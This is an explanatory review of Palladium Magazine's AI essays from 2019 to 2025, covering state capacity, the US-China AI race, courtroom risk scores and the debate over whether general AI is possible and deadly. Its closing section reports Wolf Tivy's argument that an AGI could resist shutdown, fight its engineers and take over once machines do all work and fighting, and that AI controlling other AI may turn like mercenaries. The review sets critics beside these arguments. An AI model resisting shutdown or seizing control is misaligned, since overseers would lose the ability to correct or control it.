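# Palladium Magazine on AI, state capacity and the politics of AI safety, 2019 to 2025

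## The magazine and its coverage of AI

Palladium is a San Francisco magazine of long essays on governance, politics and social philosophy. Jonah Bennett, a journalist who had covered national security, and Wolf Tivy, an engineer by training, founded it in September 2018. Between 2019 and 2025 it ran fifteen pieces mainly about artificial intelligence (AI), including policy essays, interviews and more philosophical pieces. Contributors disagree about what governments can do with AI, whether machines as capable as people are possible and would be deadly, and whether the people who campaign against that danger have made it worse. The magazine has no house position on these questions.

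### Founders, money and politics

Tivy worked on fuel cells and other green technology in Canada before he decided that the biggest obstacles to progress were not engineering problems. He told Narratives Podcast, in *Governance Futurism with Wolf Tivy* (2021), that he then built an intellectual network around the problem of governance, and that Palladium began as its flagship. Bennett's reasons had more to do with journalism. According to Flux's profile *Jonah Bennett*, he saw a shortage of responsible, high-quality work in the media and wanted to supply some. He was editor-in-chief but has since left the post.

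Samo Burja holds it now. He also founded Bismarck Analysis, a political risk consultancy that helps run the magazine's daily operations, editorial work and social media. The American Governance Foundation, a nonprofit charity, publishes Palladium. Readers and philanthropic grants fund the magazine, and a donor called Pardon has made a major gift to support its work for 2026. Palladium publishes new essays online every week, free and without advertising, and paying members get a quarterly print edition.

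The magazine calls itself non-partisan. AllSides, an American company that grades news outlets from Left to Right, rates it Center. AllSides reviewed the magazine in April and December 2023. The first reviewer found no bias towards any party, though the choice of topics, such as falling birth rates, seemed more likely to interest the center-right. The second thought the content did not fit the usual left–right division. AllSides has low confidence in the rating, and readers who voted against it mostly put the magazine on the Right.

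Some of that suspicion may come from Palladium's associations. *Silicon Valley Is Drifting Farther and Farther Right* (2026), a report in the socialist magazine Jacobin, opens at a San Francisco happy hour for local writers and publications, where left-liberals mix with nationalists, and argues that the wider tech culture has moved decisively to the right. But a city's tech culture is weak evidence about any one magazine. Palladium's own articles are better evidence, and "heterodox right" describes much of what it has printed more closely than either Center or Right does. The phrase refers loosely to writers who share the right's respect for hierarchy and achievement but not its usual suspicion of the state.

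Distrust of managerial bureaucracy is the magazine's most persistent theme. In a 2024 essay, Marko Jukic blamed a "mismanagerial class" for the decline of Intel and Boeing, arguing that great companies have missions rather than metrics. According to the summary on Palladium's archive page, Ben Landau-Taylor, who also wrote one of the AI essays, described academia that same month as a sprawling bureaucracy that had become a broken patronage machine. Harold Robertson argued in 2023 that air traffic, energy and other complex systems were eroding because their managers put goals such as diversity ahead of competence, a claim as conventionally right-wing as any the magazine has published.

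A related belief is that societies depend on capable elites. Natalia Dashan wrote in 2019 that the trouble at Yale was an elite that had forgotten what it was, and Burja argued in 2022 that powerful individuals are the best allies of crazy new ideas, in science as elsewhere. In March 2020, Daniel A. Bell and Wang Pei argued for just and useful hierarchies, and Nick Whitaker discussed the economist Garett Jones's proposal for "a little less democracy". Burja has also talked on the podcast Live Players about "functional elites" and the need to revive intellectual and cultural scenes such as San Francisco's.

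Much of the archive departs from these positions, which do not amount to a party programme. In its first two years the magazine published an argument for a land value tax, a friendly review of Mariana Mazzucato, an economist who defends an active state, and an analysis of American government by Nicolas Villarreal that reworked Marxist theory. It printed a letter from a Yale graduate who had taken part in the protests there. It also advertises a partnership with the World Economic Forum, which a magazine of the populist right would be unlikely to do.

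### State capacity

Most of these writers, left and right, share the idea of state capacity, a government's ability to carry out what it decides to do. It differs from both the size of the state and the severity of its measures. A government can spend heavily and employ millions and still fail to build a railway line. When COVID-19 arrived, Stephen Pimentel argued in Palladium that talk of America's poor preparation was often cover for interests that wanted bigger budgets, and that America lacked the competence that East Asian governments had. Two days later Jen Wei Ting described Singapore's response as effective and only minimally invasive, though she granted that Western readers would find its approach to privacy draconian.

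Landau-Taylor and Oberon Dixon-Luinenburg make a historical case for the idea in "How State Capacity Drives Industrialization", which the magazine published in February 2020. Using South Korea as their example, they argue that every wealthy country industrialised through state-led development, because a capable state has to coordinate industrial investments that take a long time to pay off.

The start of South Korea's industrial drive shows what such coordination can involve. Park Chung-hee, a general, took power in a coup in 1961, and his government arrested the country's richest businessmen. According to the policy journal American Affairs, it then offered to spare them more time in jail if they built factories. They would still owe fines, payable in shares of their companies, and thirteen of them got further concessions if they met export targets. Park wanted cement, electricity, synthetic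 fibre, iron and oil refining. South Korea had no comparative advantage in these industries and little expertise in them, but he thought them vital to a rich nation and a strong army. He nationalised oil refining and the banks, and left much of the rest to the released businessmen.

Many governments have drawn up lists of strategic industries, but Park's could act on its list. The businessmen had reason to believe the threat, and the state controlled the credit that new factories would need. Exports also gave officials a measure of success that was hard to fake, since foreign customers had no reason to buy bad goods. The bargain also shows why the idea makes many liberals uneasy, since it began with arrests and a government strong enough to direct its tycoons in this way could direct anyone else.

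Economists have argued for decades over whether the method worked. In *Manufacturing Revolutions*, Lane (2025) studied a later period, South Korea's drive from 1973 to 1979 to build heavy and chemical industries. He assembled new data and used the timing of the policies' start and end to trace their effects during and after the drive. He found that the policies promoted the industries they targeted. This supports the two essayists' claim about South Korea. It gives much less support to their claim about every wealthy country, which would need similar research on many other cases.

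AI is relevant to this debate partly because it might give a state new abilities, for example to watch, predict and administer. It is also an industry that a state might try to build, steer or restrain, much as Park did with cement and iron. A government that struggles with older tasks may also struggle with managing AI.

### The AI pieces, 2019 to 2025

The essays on AI use a few technical terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly everything. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals or values that people intend for it. The AI safety movement consists of the researchers, funders and campaigners who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems.

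Palladium began covering AI early and rather sceptically. In March 2019 it published Pasha Kamyshev's argument that machine learning in the courts was mostly hype. On 5 July Ryan Khurana wrote that excitement about automation was pushing companies into disastrous projects. The tone changed later that month, when Palladium ran Tivy's interview with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had warned about AI risk for ten years and thought that governments might need to regulate concentrated computing power. In December Kamyshev complained that America's AI strategy was disorganised and unambitious. Palladium published four pieces on AI that year, excluding a 1 April essay in which Jukic told readers to worry about the octopus instead of AI.

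For the next three years, Palladium discussed AI mostly on its podcast. Palladium lists a June 2019 episode, already out by then, with Nick Cassimatis, a former AI professor, on AGI and unemployment. In January 2020, Tivy and Kamyshev spent an hour and forty-two minutes on AI grand strategy. According to the episode notes on Palladium's podcast page, they worried that "we are building digital totalitarianism" and had no idea how to reconcile it with a good society. That April, during its pandemic coverage, Palladium released an episode in which Daniel Faggella discussed AI as a "superweapon" for social and geopolitical control.

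Palladium published few essays on AI in these years. The closest it came in the winter of 2020–21 was an interview with Kevin Kelly, the founder of *Wired*, on whether technology has a will of its own. The release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 changed little at first. Eight days later Palladium published a conversation between Burja and the Slovenian band Laibach that touched on AI, the Apocalypse and the occupation of Europe. The magazine then returned to electric cars, Azerbaijan and the history of nuclear power.

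Six of the fifteen pieces appeared within about eighteen weeks in the second half of 2023. The first two took such different views that Palladium evidently had no editorial line on AI to defend. On 3 August it ran an essay by Ash Milton, one of its editors, who thought that investors' hype did not reflect the real impact of deep learning, the technique behind current AI. A week later it ran one by Tivy, who thought that AGI was possible and would probably kill everyone.

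The rest of the cluster followed in November and December. Tivy and his colleague Matt Ellison had explained on Palladium's podcast why the magazine and a partner, Wild Studios, were hosting an "AI Conclave", a month-long pop-up campus in Spain planned for that November. In the magazine, Tivy answered the philosopher Nick Land, whom he credits with articulating a crisis of humanism in the face of AI, and advised readers to embrace their own will to power. Miya Perry argued that even a benevolent AI would be a bad idea. In "God Hates Singletons", published on 1 December, Tivy argued that nobody can align AI and that it is unlikely to produce a singleton, a single agent or authority with lasting control over the whole world. Burja's interview with the musician Grimes, on civilisation, the universe and the dawn of AI, came out a week later.

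Her interview appeared in the magazine's twelfth print issue, *Silicon Nemesis*, which the editors announced on 7 December. The issue presented Grimes as "the inescapable agent of humanity's downfall" (Palladium, 2024). The staff launched it on 21 December at a party in San Francisco that also marked three years in print. Palladium's *Print Editions* lists fifteen issues between May 2022 and November 2025, on themes from imperial frontiers to state religion, and *Silicon Nemesis* is the only one with AI as its theme.

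Palladium's editors did not take sides. In the passage that AllSides quotes, they report that many technologists expect a runaway intelligence explosion within a couple of years, which might annihilate mankind, while others look forward to a golden age of growth and scientific progress. "Only time will tell", they add. They were more certain that AI raised problems about the nature of humanity, the limits of knowledge and "our cosmic destiny", which helps to explain why so much of the 2023 writing reads as philosophy rather than policy.

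Palladium then published less often on AI and turned to more practical subjects, with two pieces in 2024 and three in 2025. In May 2024 Avital Balwit asked whether people could be happy once AI had taken over their work, and in August Grace Werner argued that an us-versus-them framing gives China a reason to join a risky AI arms race. In January 2025 Landau-Taylor attacked the strategy of the "doomers", a critical label for those who expect advanced AI to destroy humanity. In April Omar Shams proposed putting AI's computers on the Moon, arguing that the Earth cannot meet their energy needs indefinitely. In November the magazine published "The Platonic Case Against AI Slop", Agathon's essay on the flood of low-grade machine-made content. The newsletter titles in Palladium's *Sitemap* (2025) include no fourth AI piece for that year.

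The total of fifteen would be slightly higher under a looser count, which could include Bennett's 2019 essay on the American ban on Huawei or Cat Orman's history of military drones. Either way, AI was a minor subject for the magazine. At roughly one long article a week, fifteen in seven years is about one in twenty-five. Palladium's editors produced much of the coverage. Tivy wrote or conducted four of the pieces, and Milton and Burja did one each. AI became a regular subject only in 2026, when Palladium published six essays on it between August and early December alone, as many as in the 2023 cluster.

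## State capacity: what governments can do with AI

### Strategy and the arms race

In July 2017 China published a national AI plan that aimed to make it the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Pasha Kamyshev, a software developer at Microsoft, compared the plan with America's efforts in *America Needs a More Ambitious AI Strategy* (2019). He thought its proposals for "intelligent government" were unrealistic and its treatment of law and ethics was thin. But he argued that even if half of the plan was hype, the other half would be a massive step towards a society that runs on AI.

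America had nothing similar. The White House had launched a website for national AI efforts that March, but Kamyshev found that it just collected separate agencies' plans. Some of the plans impressed him. The Department of Transportation tied self-driving cars to the clear goal of cutting the roughly 37,000 deaths a year on American roads, and the Pentagon wanted its own AI expertise so that it would depend less on companies that might refuse to work with it. But he found no account of what the country as a whole wanted from AI, and he complained that America was playing "not to lose".

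Kamyshev doubted that more money would fix this, because officials who know little about AI cannot tell which projects deserve it. He wanted the government to work on four neglected problems instead. First, it needed engineers who agreed with its aims, and it could win them over with work more meaningful than advertising. He gave "not losing to China" a C- as a goal. Second, the country had to decide what it wanted AI to improve, since machine learning optimises whatever measure people give it. Third, researchers needed better controls and replication, because managers often credited AI with gains that came from ordinary bug fixes. Fourth, he wanted children to learn advanced mathematics as early as possible, because he expected computing power to become too expensive a substitute for understanding.

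Kamyshev saw some merit in Jaan Tallinn's proposal to regulate large computing clusters, but feared that it would set the state against technology companies just when the two needed to work together.

American companies took the lead without any such plan, which counts against Kamyshev's argument. *The AI Grand Bargain* (Buchanan and Collins, 2025) puts Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI ahead on almost all assessments of general capability. American labs got there by spending heavily on compute, the approach Kamyshev thought too expensive to last. His argument holds up better as a claim about putting AI to use. *Two Loops* (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2026) reports that leading American labs have concentrated on the most powerful models, while China has organised around open development and rapid deployment across its economy. Washington has also tried to supply the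 missing strategy, with an AI action plan in July 2025.

Grace Werner agrees with Kamyshev that AI matters greatly to national power, and believes it is too powerful to let a rival gain the advantage. But she worries about what happens when Americans keep saying so. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (2024) describes how AI companies moved within two years from promising benefits for all humanity to warning about China. The warnings are useful at home because fear of China is almost the only argument that wins support from both parties for large public spending. But Chinese leaders hear them too, and if they come to believe that the leader in AI will dominate permanently, they have reason to do whatever it takes to catch up, or to stop the leader by disrupting the supply of advanced chips. Werner fears that this could mean an attack on Taiwan.

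Werner sees a feedback loop already at work. America restricted chip exports. China then restricted exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and in May 2024 announced a $47.5 billion fund for its own chip industry. Werner also doubts that America can keep its lead for long, partly because companies cannot fully protect against a state stealing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. She would offer other countries controlled access to the best models on secure hardware and help them build their own industries, so that they have less to fear from falling behind.

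Kamyshev and Werner agree that beating China is a poor reason to build AI, Kamyshev because it does not inspire engineers and Werner because it alarms Beijing. They disagree about ambition, however. Kamyshev wants America to want to win and to say so, which could make the country less safe if Werner is right.

The timeline weakens Werner's argument. As Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) points out, China set its 2030 goal in 2017, years before the rhetoric she describes. American rhetoric may have sped up the race, but it cannot have started it. Even the claim that it sped up the race is hard to prove, because export controls would have given China a reason to build its own chips whatever Americans said. Verity Harding's position in a Bennett School anthology (2026) is more defensible. She argues that competition between nations over AI is inevitable, but that calling it an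 arms race can make things worse.

Werner's argument also depended on a comfortable American lead. She estimated that China was about a year behind and conceded that alarm might be reasonable if Beijing were fully committed while Washington lagged. By July 2026, DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) put the gap at a few months. But Washington is not lagging in commitment. The Kroc Institute notes that Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, announced a strategy in January 2026 to make the American military an "AI-first" force.

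### Machine learning in the courts

Any strategy depends on officials who can tell whether a tool works. In *Machine Learning in the Judicial System Is Mostly Hype* (2019), Kamyshev examined in detail the statistical scores that American courts use to help decide bail and sentencing. The best known, COMPAS, uses 137 questions to rate, from 1 to 10, the risk that an offender will commit another crime within two years.

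Researchers had tested COMPAS against workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The workers read short descriptions, each giving seven facts about a defendant from Broward County, Florida, and predicted who would reoffend. They earned an extra $5 if they got more than 65% right. As a group, they did very slightly better than COMPAS on a set of 1,000 defendants. A rule that put everyone with three or more prior convictions in the high-risk group did about as well. Kamyshev concluded that either the software was not very good or the data did not contain the information needed to predict reoffending.

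Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* (2020) and got nearly the same result under similar conditions, in which people learned after each case whether they had been right. Judges get no such feedback. When the researchers withheld it, or used other datasets, algorithms did better than people. The original experiment is therefore weak evidence that people predict as well as software. The simple rule is a bigger problem for the makers of COMPAS, since a judge could apply it without any software.

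Kamyshev's argument about feedback loops applies however accurate the score is today. Suppose the first version of a system rates all murderers as too dangerous to release, and courts imprison them for life. None of them commits another crime outside, so when engineers retrain the system on the new records, the data seem to show that murderers never reoffend. The error can also run the other way if prison makes drug users more likely to commit crimes, because harsher sentences will then produce the reoffending that justifies still higher scores. A website can get round such problems by treating some users at random, but a court cannot give defendants random risk scores, so more data will not necessarily improve the system.

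Kamyshev also thought the scores distorted incentives. Punishing people for past convictions gives them a reason not to commit crimes. But a score may also go up because someone lives in a certain postcode, and then the court is in effect punishing them for where they live, which no legislature has made a crime. He compared this with Chinese social credit, which also scores people partly on conduct that is not criminal, though he wrote that China at least did so deliberately, while American courts were doing it by accident.

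Kamyshev went too far when he claimed that nothing in a court's core purpose requires prediction. One of the purposes he lists is keeping dangerous people locked up, and a court has to predict who is dangerous. Bail decisions are also largely predictions. He describes a study in which an algorithm did better than judges at predicting who would miss a court date or commit a crime while awaiting one. Judges did well with low-risk defendants but badly with the riskiest. He wanted courts to use that result to train judges, but did not think it justified giving them the algorithm's scores.

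Kamyshev's most disputed claim is that racial bias is not the problem. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, had reported in 2016 that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants high risk far more often than white ones. Kamyshev used ProPublica's figures to argue that comparing these error rates was a poor test of bias.

| Broward County defendants | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
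| Labelled high risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Labelled low risk, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those labelled high risk | 63% | 59% |

Black defendants labeled high risk reoffended slightly more often than white defendants with the same label. He argued that they should have reoffended less often if the software were marking black defendants as high risk without cause. When he split the defendants in the Mechanical Turk study by number of prior convictions, the racial gap in wrong high-risk predictions shrank or reversed. Among people with one or two priors, the rate of such errors was 38.5% for white defendants and 28.6% for black defendants.

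The mathematics supports part of this. Call the share of a group that reoffends p, the share of its high-risk members who reoffend V, and the share of its reoffenders whom the score misses M. The share of non-reoffenders who get a high-risk label is then

p/(1 − p) × (1 − V)/V × (1 − M).

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that if V and M are the same for two groups but p differs, the rate of false alarms must also differ. No imperfect score can satisfy both ProPublica's test and Kamyshev's when the groups reoffend at different rates, so unequal false alarms alone do not prove that the software misjudges anyone.

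But they do not make the inequality harmless, and Kamyshev was wrong to treat one common statistic as settling the question, though he was right about the statistic itself. Among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, black defendants were still about twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk. The records also count arrests rather than crimes. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, both the prior convictions and the recorded reoffending will reflect that, and Kamyshev's comparisons cannot detect it. This is close to his own point about feedback loops, in which past decisions by the justice system contaminate the data.

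Kamyshev preferred to use machine learning to study courts. Chen, in *Machine Learning and the Rule of Law*, suggests using a model to predict judges' decisions, so that reviewers can look for bias in the cases it predicts poorly. The facts of those cases may not strongly favor either outcome, which would leave the judge more open to irrelevant influences.

Language models can now work with the written evidence that Kamyshev thought was beyond machine learning. Paar (2026) considers whether AI could assess evidence and establish the facts of a case, and concludes that making room for AI judges would require radically rethinking what courts are for in a democracy. This supports Kamyshev's view that people accept verdicts because the process is open to scrutiny, so better software would not be enough to make people accept AI verdicts.

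### Automation on faith

In *The Threat of Automation Is a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (2019), Ryan Khurana, a former associate editor of Palladium, argued that shared belief leads organisations to adopt tools before they know that the tools work. Managers automate because their competitors do, and treat each failure as a temporary setback. To prepare for machines, they break jobs into explicit tasks with precise metrics, which makes the work easier to hand to low-paid contractors even if the machines never arrive. As a result, workers become less secure and companies lose knowledge that nobody had written down.

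Tesla is Khurana's main example. It planned to make 100,000 Model 3 cars in 2017 but took until October 2018 to deliver that many, partly because it had spent heavily on robots that performed worse than people. Elon Musk later admitted that "humans are underrated". Khurana also found human labour behind products that companies sold as automatic. People were impersonating Google's telephone assistant on up to a quarter of its calls, and 40% of 2,830 supposedly AI-focused European start-ups used no machine learning at all. His other main example, the two Boeing 737 Max crashes that killed 346 people, fits less well. Boeing added the flight software to correct a handling problem caused by new engines, not because it believed in a future without pilots.

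Khurana's argument is weakest where he predicts that deep learning would probably never replace people completely on complex tasks. Anthropic released an AI agent in February 2026 that could do legal work, among other things, according to The Market Monetarist's *No, AI Will Not Take Your Job Within the next Two Years* (2026). Shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells legal information, fell 16% in a day. Investors were acting on a forecast, much as Khurana described, but this time the forecast was based on a product that could do some of the work. His advice to check results before reorganising around them holds whether or not his prediction is right, and it applies as much to a court or a ministry as to a car factory.

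### Control without capacity

Technocracy means rule by experts and technical systems in place of political judgement. It is easy to confuse with state capacity because a government with more data and control looks more capable. Dylan Levi King's history of Chinese local government, *The Second Death of Jiao Yulu* (2021), shows how a government can have one without the other.

Jiao Yulu was an official who worked himself to death in rural Henan in the 1960s. He had fought desertification by planting paulownia trees, an idea he got from local people, not his superiors. King uses him to represent the "Two Initiatives", a principle Mao set out in 1956 that policy in such a large and varied country should come from local as well as central authorities. Mao seldom kept to it, but Deng Xiaoping did. In the 1970s farmers secretly divided collective land among themselves, met their government quotas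 and did what they liked with the surplus. The central government backed the practice from 1979, and by 1985 it was well established. Township companies and their later privatisation also began as local experiments. The law was vague enough to allow this. A strict reading of the 1982 constitution could have made even the Special Economic Zones illegal.

King argues that Xi Jinping is closing this space. Party inspectors pursue corrupt officials and cautious ones who only go through the motions. Some officials rushed to act for fear of censure and were then warned against hasty experiments. Xi also wants clear laws to replace ambiguity that used to be useful. The Party's programme for a "smart rule of law" calls for big data and AI throughout the legal system, and Shanghai has tested software to assist in criminal cases. Tu Zipei, a former Alibaba executive, describes a model that would merge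 government and commercial data into one master file per person. The leadership could then rely less on the judgement of local officials, which it hopes will end corruption.

Such a system could make government worse even if it got every official to follow instructions. A policy that suits tropical Hainan may fail in arid Shanxi, and a local official who is not free to depart from it cannot find out what would work better. King thinks China risks losing the kind of experience that trained its present leaders, including Xi.

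Local freedom also did serious harm, as King acknowledges. Local governments sold land that people were living on. Bo Xilai ran the city of Chongqing on personal authority and risky bank loans, and the central government discovered the problems only when it investigated his deputy. Better data might have exposed him sooner. The urge to centralise predates AI. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* traces the Party's concern with "managing society" to the Soviet collapse and the protests of 1989, from which its leaders learned to detect grievances early. AI makes centralising easier, though King is unsure how much the technology will deliver.

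His boldest claim is that China and the West are converging on strong central states that govern isolated individuals through technology from commercial companies. Several Palladium podcasts raise the same fear, including Tivy and Kamyshev's episode on "digital totalitarianism" and *Dan Faggella on AI as a Superweapon* (2020). Kamyshev's essay on strategy had already called mass surveillance and control of behaviour the natural use of AI, and allowed that it might have value, though nobody had explained what. In *The Digital State and its Psyche* (2021), Tivy and Ash Milton responded to King's essay and asked why management by digital technology was becoming a dominant philosophy of government in both China and the West. When King joined Milton for *Dylan Levi King on China's Western Technocracy* (2022), he was a little more hopeful and still saw room for experiment on China's frontiers.

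The comparison seems limited, because American courts adopted risk scores piecemeal, with no master file or central plan. A badly run collection of scores can still lead to unjust treatment, but it gives the federal government nothing like the control the Chinese government wants.

### Cheap Chinese models

Kamyshev and Werner both described China as trying to catch up. In July 2026 Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, released Kimi K3, which performed about as well on benchmarks as Fable, one of Anthropic's best models. K3 is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it and run it on their own hardware. Francis (2026), who runs a company that sells AI to police forces, argues that such releases could ruin the American labs.

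Research and training can take more than half of a major lab's computing costs. A company that runs K3 for customers pays none of these costs, so it can charge less. Francis adds that Chinese labs may have saved on training through distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. If American labs lose their customers, they lose the money and the motive to build the next model. He thinks this would endanger American military supremacy, especially if AI begins to improve itself and the first country to reach that point gains a permanent lead.

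One response would be to pressure large American companies to avoid foreign open-weight models. Francis doubts this goes far enough, since foreign labs could still distil any model sold to the public. He would rather the government subsidise training and keep the full versions for itself and its partners, leaving weaker ones for the public. This is industrial policy to build a strong army, as in Park Chung-hee's South Korea, except that the state would also be a main customer.

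Francis treats China as a single rational actor, which he acknowledges is an assumption. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* instead describes many actors with different commercial strategies. Distillation is also disputed. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic and some American politicians accuse Chinese start-ups of it, and that Beijing calls the charge "groundless". *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) accepts distillation as one cause of low Chinese costs, alongside more efficient design, and lists the wish to undercut American labs among several motives for open release. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes open release largely as a way to make up for a shortage of computing power.

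His fear had not yet come true by August 2026. American businesses were becoming more open to Chinese models, but customers were still paying high prices for the hardest work. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among models, Anthropic took roughly half of all spending with only about 12% of the usage, according to an analysis that Fortune (2026) cites. Francis concedes that his subsidy may be unnecessary if customers keep paying those prices.

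In "The Limits of AI as an Economic Weapon", which Palladium published in October 2026, Max Bessler argues that the same split in the market could deny America one of its best tools of economic coercion. A country that controls a central system on which others depend can threaten to cut them off, a method the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call "weaponized interdependence". In *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)*, Sahay (2026) gives the example of America doing this with the SWIFT banking network. The threat loses force once there is a good substitute, and nobody can remotely switch off a model that a company runs on its own machines.

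Earlier in 2026 the American government tried to withhold Fable from everyone but American citizens, and the model became unavailable worldwide for three weeks. According to The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*, this prompted many companies to examine their dependence on individual labs and encouraged them to try open-weight models. The weaker public versions in Francis's plan could give foreign customers another reason to leave American labs. Werner's offer of controlled access would keep them on American systems, but countries have less reason to accept it if they can download something nearly as good. China may help America here, because it is moving towards security reviews for its most capable open models and may keep the most sensitive ones at home, though it could not recall the copies that foreigners have already downloaded.

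## Is general AI possible, deadly or alignable?

### Two editors in August 2023

Ash Milton thought AI was a set of tools to which investors had attached a false story about progress. Wolf Tivy thought the story was roughly true and that the progress would probably end in human extinction.

In *You Can't Trust the AI Hype* (2023), Milton traces the hype to a common belief in the technology industry that the most important problems are engineering problems. The industry has an interest in spreading this belief because it is paid to solve those problems. The belief goes furthest in AI, where human weakness itself is treated as the problem and machines as the solution. Decades of science fiction have made this idea so familiar that people accept it without looking closely at what a given tool can do.

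Like Khurana, Milton found people doing work that companies sold as automatic. A friend of his had an intern label video by hand and called it AI. The friend planned to build the software later if the clients liked the results. Scale AI, a San Francisco company then worth $7.3 billion, used about 240,000 workers, many of them in Africa and Asia, to label data. It hired them through an agency with a different name. Milton thinks companies hide such work because investors believe real AI must work without people.

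Milton also thinks hype makes prices less informative. Friedrich Hayek argued that prices combine what many people privately know. If most investors believe the same story, prices mainly reflect its popularity, and investors who doubt it may still buy in the hope of selling at a profit. An investment manager and two lawyers told Milton that they used AI for tasks such as transcribing and editing. The manager and one of the lawyers expected it to cut some junior or support jobs, but not to replace people valued for their judgement and relationships. Milton concluded that deep learning had no way, even in theory, to fundamentally change how institutions work.

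Later evidence has weakened his view of the tools. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. This was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's tasks, which are largely software, the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Models that can finish three working days of skilled work go a long way towards passing the test of independence that Milton thought companies were faking.

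METR's results are less relevant to his economic argument. Investors can be right about a technology and still pay too much for it, as they did with the early internet, and a long time horizon on software tasks does not show how much a model is worth to a law firm. But Milton was too confident about institutions. One of the lawyers he interviewed described routine document checking as a way for juniors to "pay your dues". If software does that work, firms will have to find another way to train senior lawyers, which would be a fairly basic change.

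### From possible to deadly

Tivy opens *Artificial General Intelligence Is Possible and Deadly* (2023), which Palladium reprinted in *Silicon Nemesis*, with a dinner party at which he told guests that AI would "probably kill us all". When one replied that a machine is only a tool, Tivy asked what would happen if he got into a fight with his tool. In Tivy's view, an AGI would be able to make its own plans, recognise people who stood in its way and resist being switched off by them.

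Tivy starts by claiming that general intelligence is real. Humans can master metallurgy, farming and war, while beavers stick to a much narrower way of life. People throughout history have recognised cleverness, and IQ tests roughly measure it. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, objects that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. He cites the psychologist Edwin Boring, who admitted in 1923 that intelligence, as psychologists measured it, was whatever the tests tested. He adds that when two AI researchers collected about seventy expert definitions, no two quite agreed. This is a fair complaint about IQ, but Tivy's argument does not depend on a single scale. Machines that were better than people at running mines, designing robots and fighting wars would be a threat whether or not those skills had anything in common.

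Tivy then argues that a computer could have such abilities. There are problems that no program can solve, such as deciding for every possible program whether it will ever stop, and some formal definitions of perfect intelligence are uncomputable for similar reasons. Tivy replies that these definitions demand exact or optimal answers in every case, whereas human intelligence is approximate, so a program would only need to do better than people on average. He admits that nobody had a theory of how such a program would work. But human brains already have these abilities, and anyone who thinks that machines never will has to explain what brains have that machines cannot.

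He thought in 2023 that the engineering was nearly ready. By some estimates, it was already possible to buy as much computing power as a human brain has. The field still lacked the ideas needed to combine separate abilities into one agent. No program could yet report what it had learned from experience over the past week, or decide to withhold it. He refused to predict a date because someone working in a basement might publish the answer tomorrow, or the field might stall for twenty years.

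Some researchers still expect scaling to reach a limit. Manny Rincon-Cruz's "The Limits of Scale", which Palladium published on 3 December 2026, disputes a belief that many investors took from the computer scientist Rich Sutton, that more computation would be enough to produce superintelligence. Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argued that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit cheap computing had beaten methods built on human knowledge. Rincon-Cruz objects that human knowledge limits today's AI. Sutton partly agrees, and Rogers (2026) quotes him describing language models as also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". The leading researchers Yann LeCun and Ilya Sutskever also doubt that scale is enough. But Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon,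 and METR's results show no sign of a limit. Where a computer can check the answers, a model can also learn from its own attempts, so existing human knowledge need not limit it. A limit on scaling would be a bigger problem for the investors Milton criticised than for Tivy, who expected AGI to need new ideas.

If someone does build AGI, it could run mines and factories, and robots could make more robots. Tivy expects people to help with this because it would be profitable. Humans would eventually be left with roles such as owning things and collecting entitlements. To keep these roles, they would need either real power over the machines or machines that wanted to look after them.

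Tivy doubts that people could keep an AI cleverer than themselves safe, or keep power over it, for long. Engineers normally make a system safe by letting it fail, switching it off and trying again, but he argues that they can't do this with a cleverer system that fights back. Such a system will also find more ways to meet its goals that its makers never intended. He compares using some AI systems to control others with hiring mercenaries, who eventually realize that they, not their employers, hold the weapons.

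Critics of similar arguments doubt that control would disappear so suddenly. Garfinkel, in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, questions whether we should expect huge jumps in the abilities of a single system. Without such jumps, engineers would probably see milder failures first, in systems they could still switch off. Barnett, in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, thinks it more likely that no individual AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments. Tivy can largely accept Barnett's point, because his own argument does not need a surprise attack, or one machine that could win alone, if machines together do all the work and fighting. Garfinkel's objection is harder for Tivy to answer, because a slow transition would give engineers many more chances to correct mistakes than Tivy allows.

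Tivy thinks the transition could be very fast, through recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI designs a better one. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), however, AI researcher Nathan Lambert predicts that models will be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run large clusters of AI chips. He expects this to make experiments much easier, but not to make the models dramatically different in nature.

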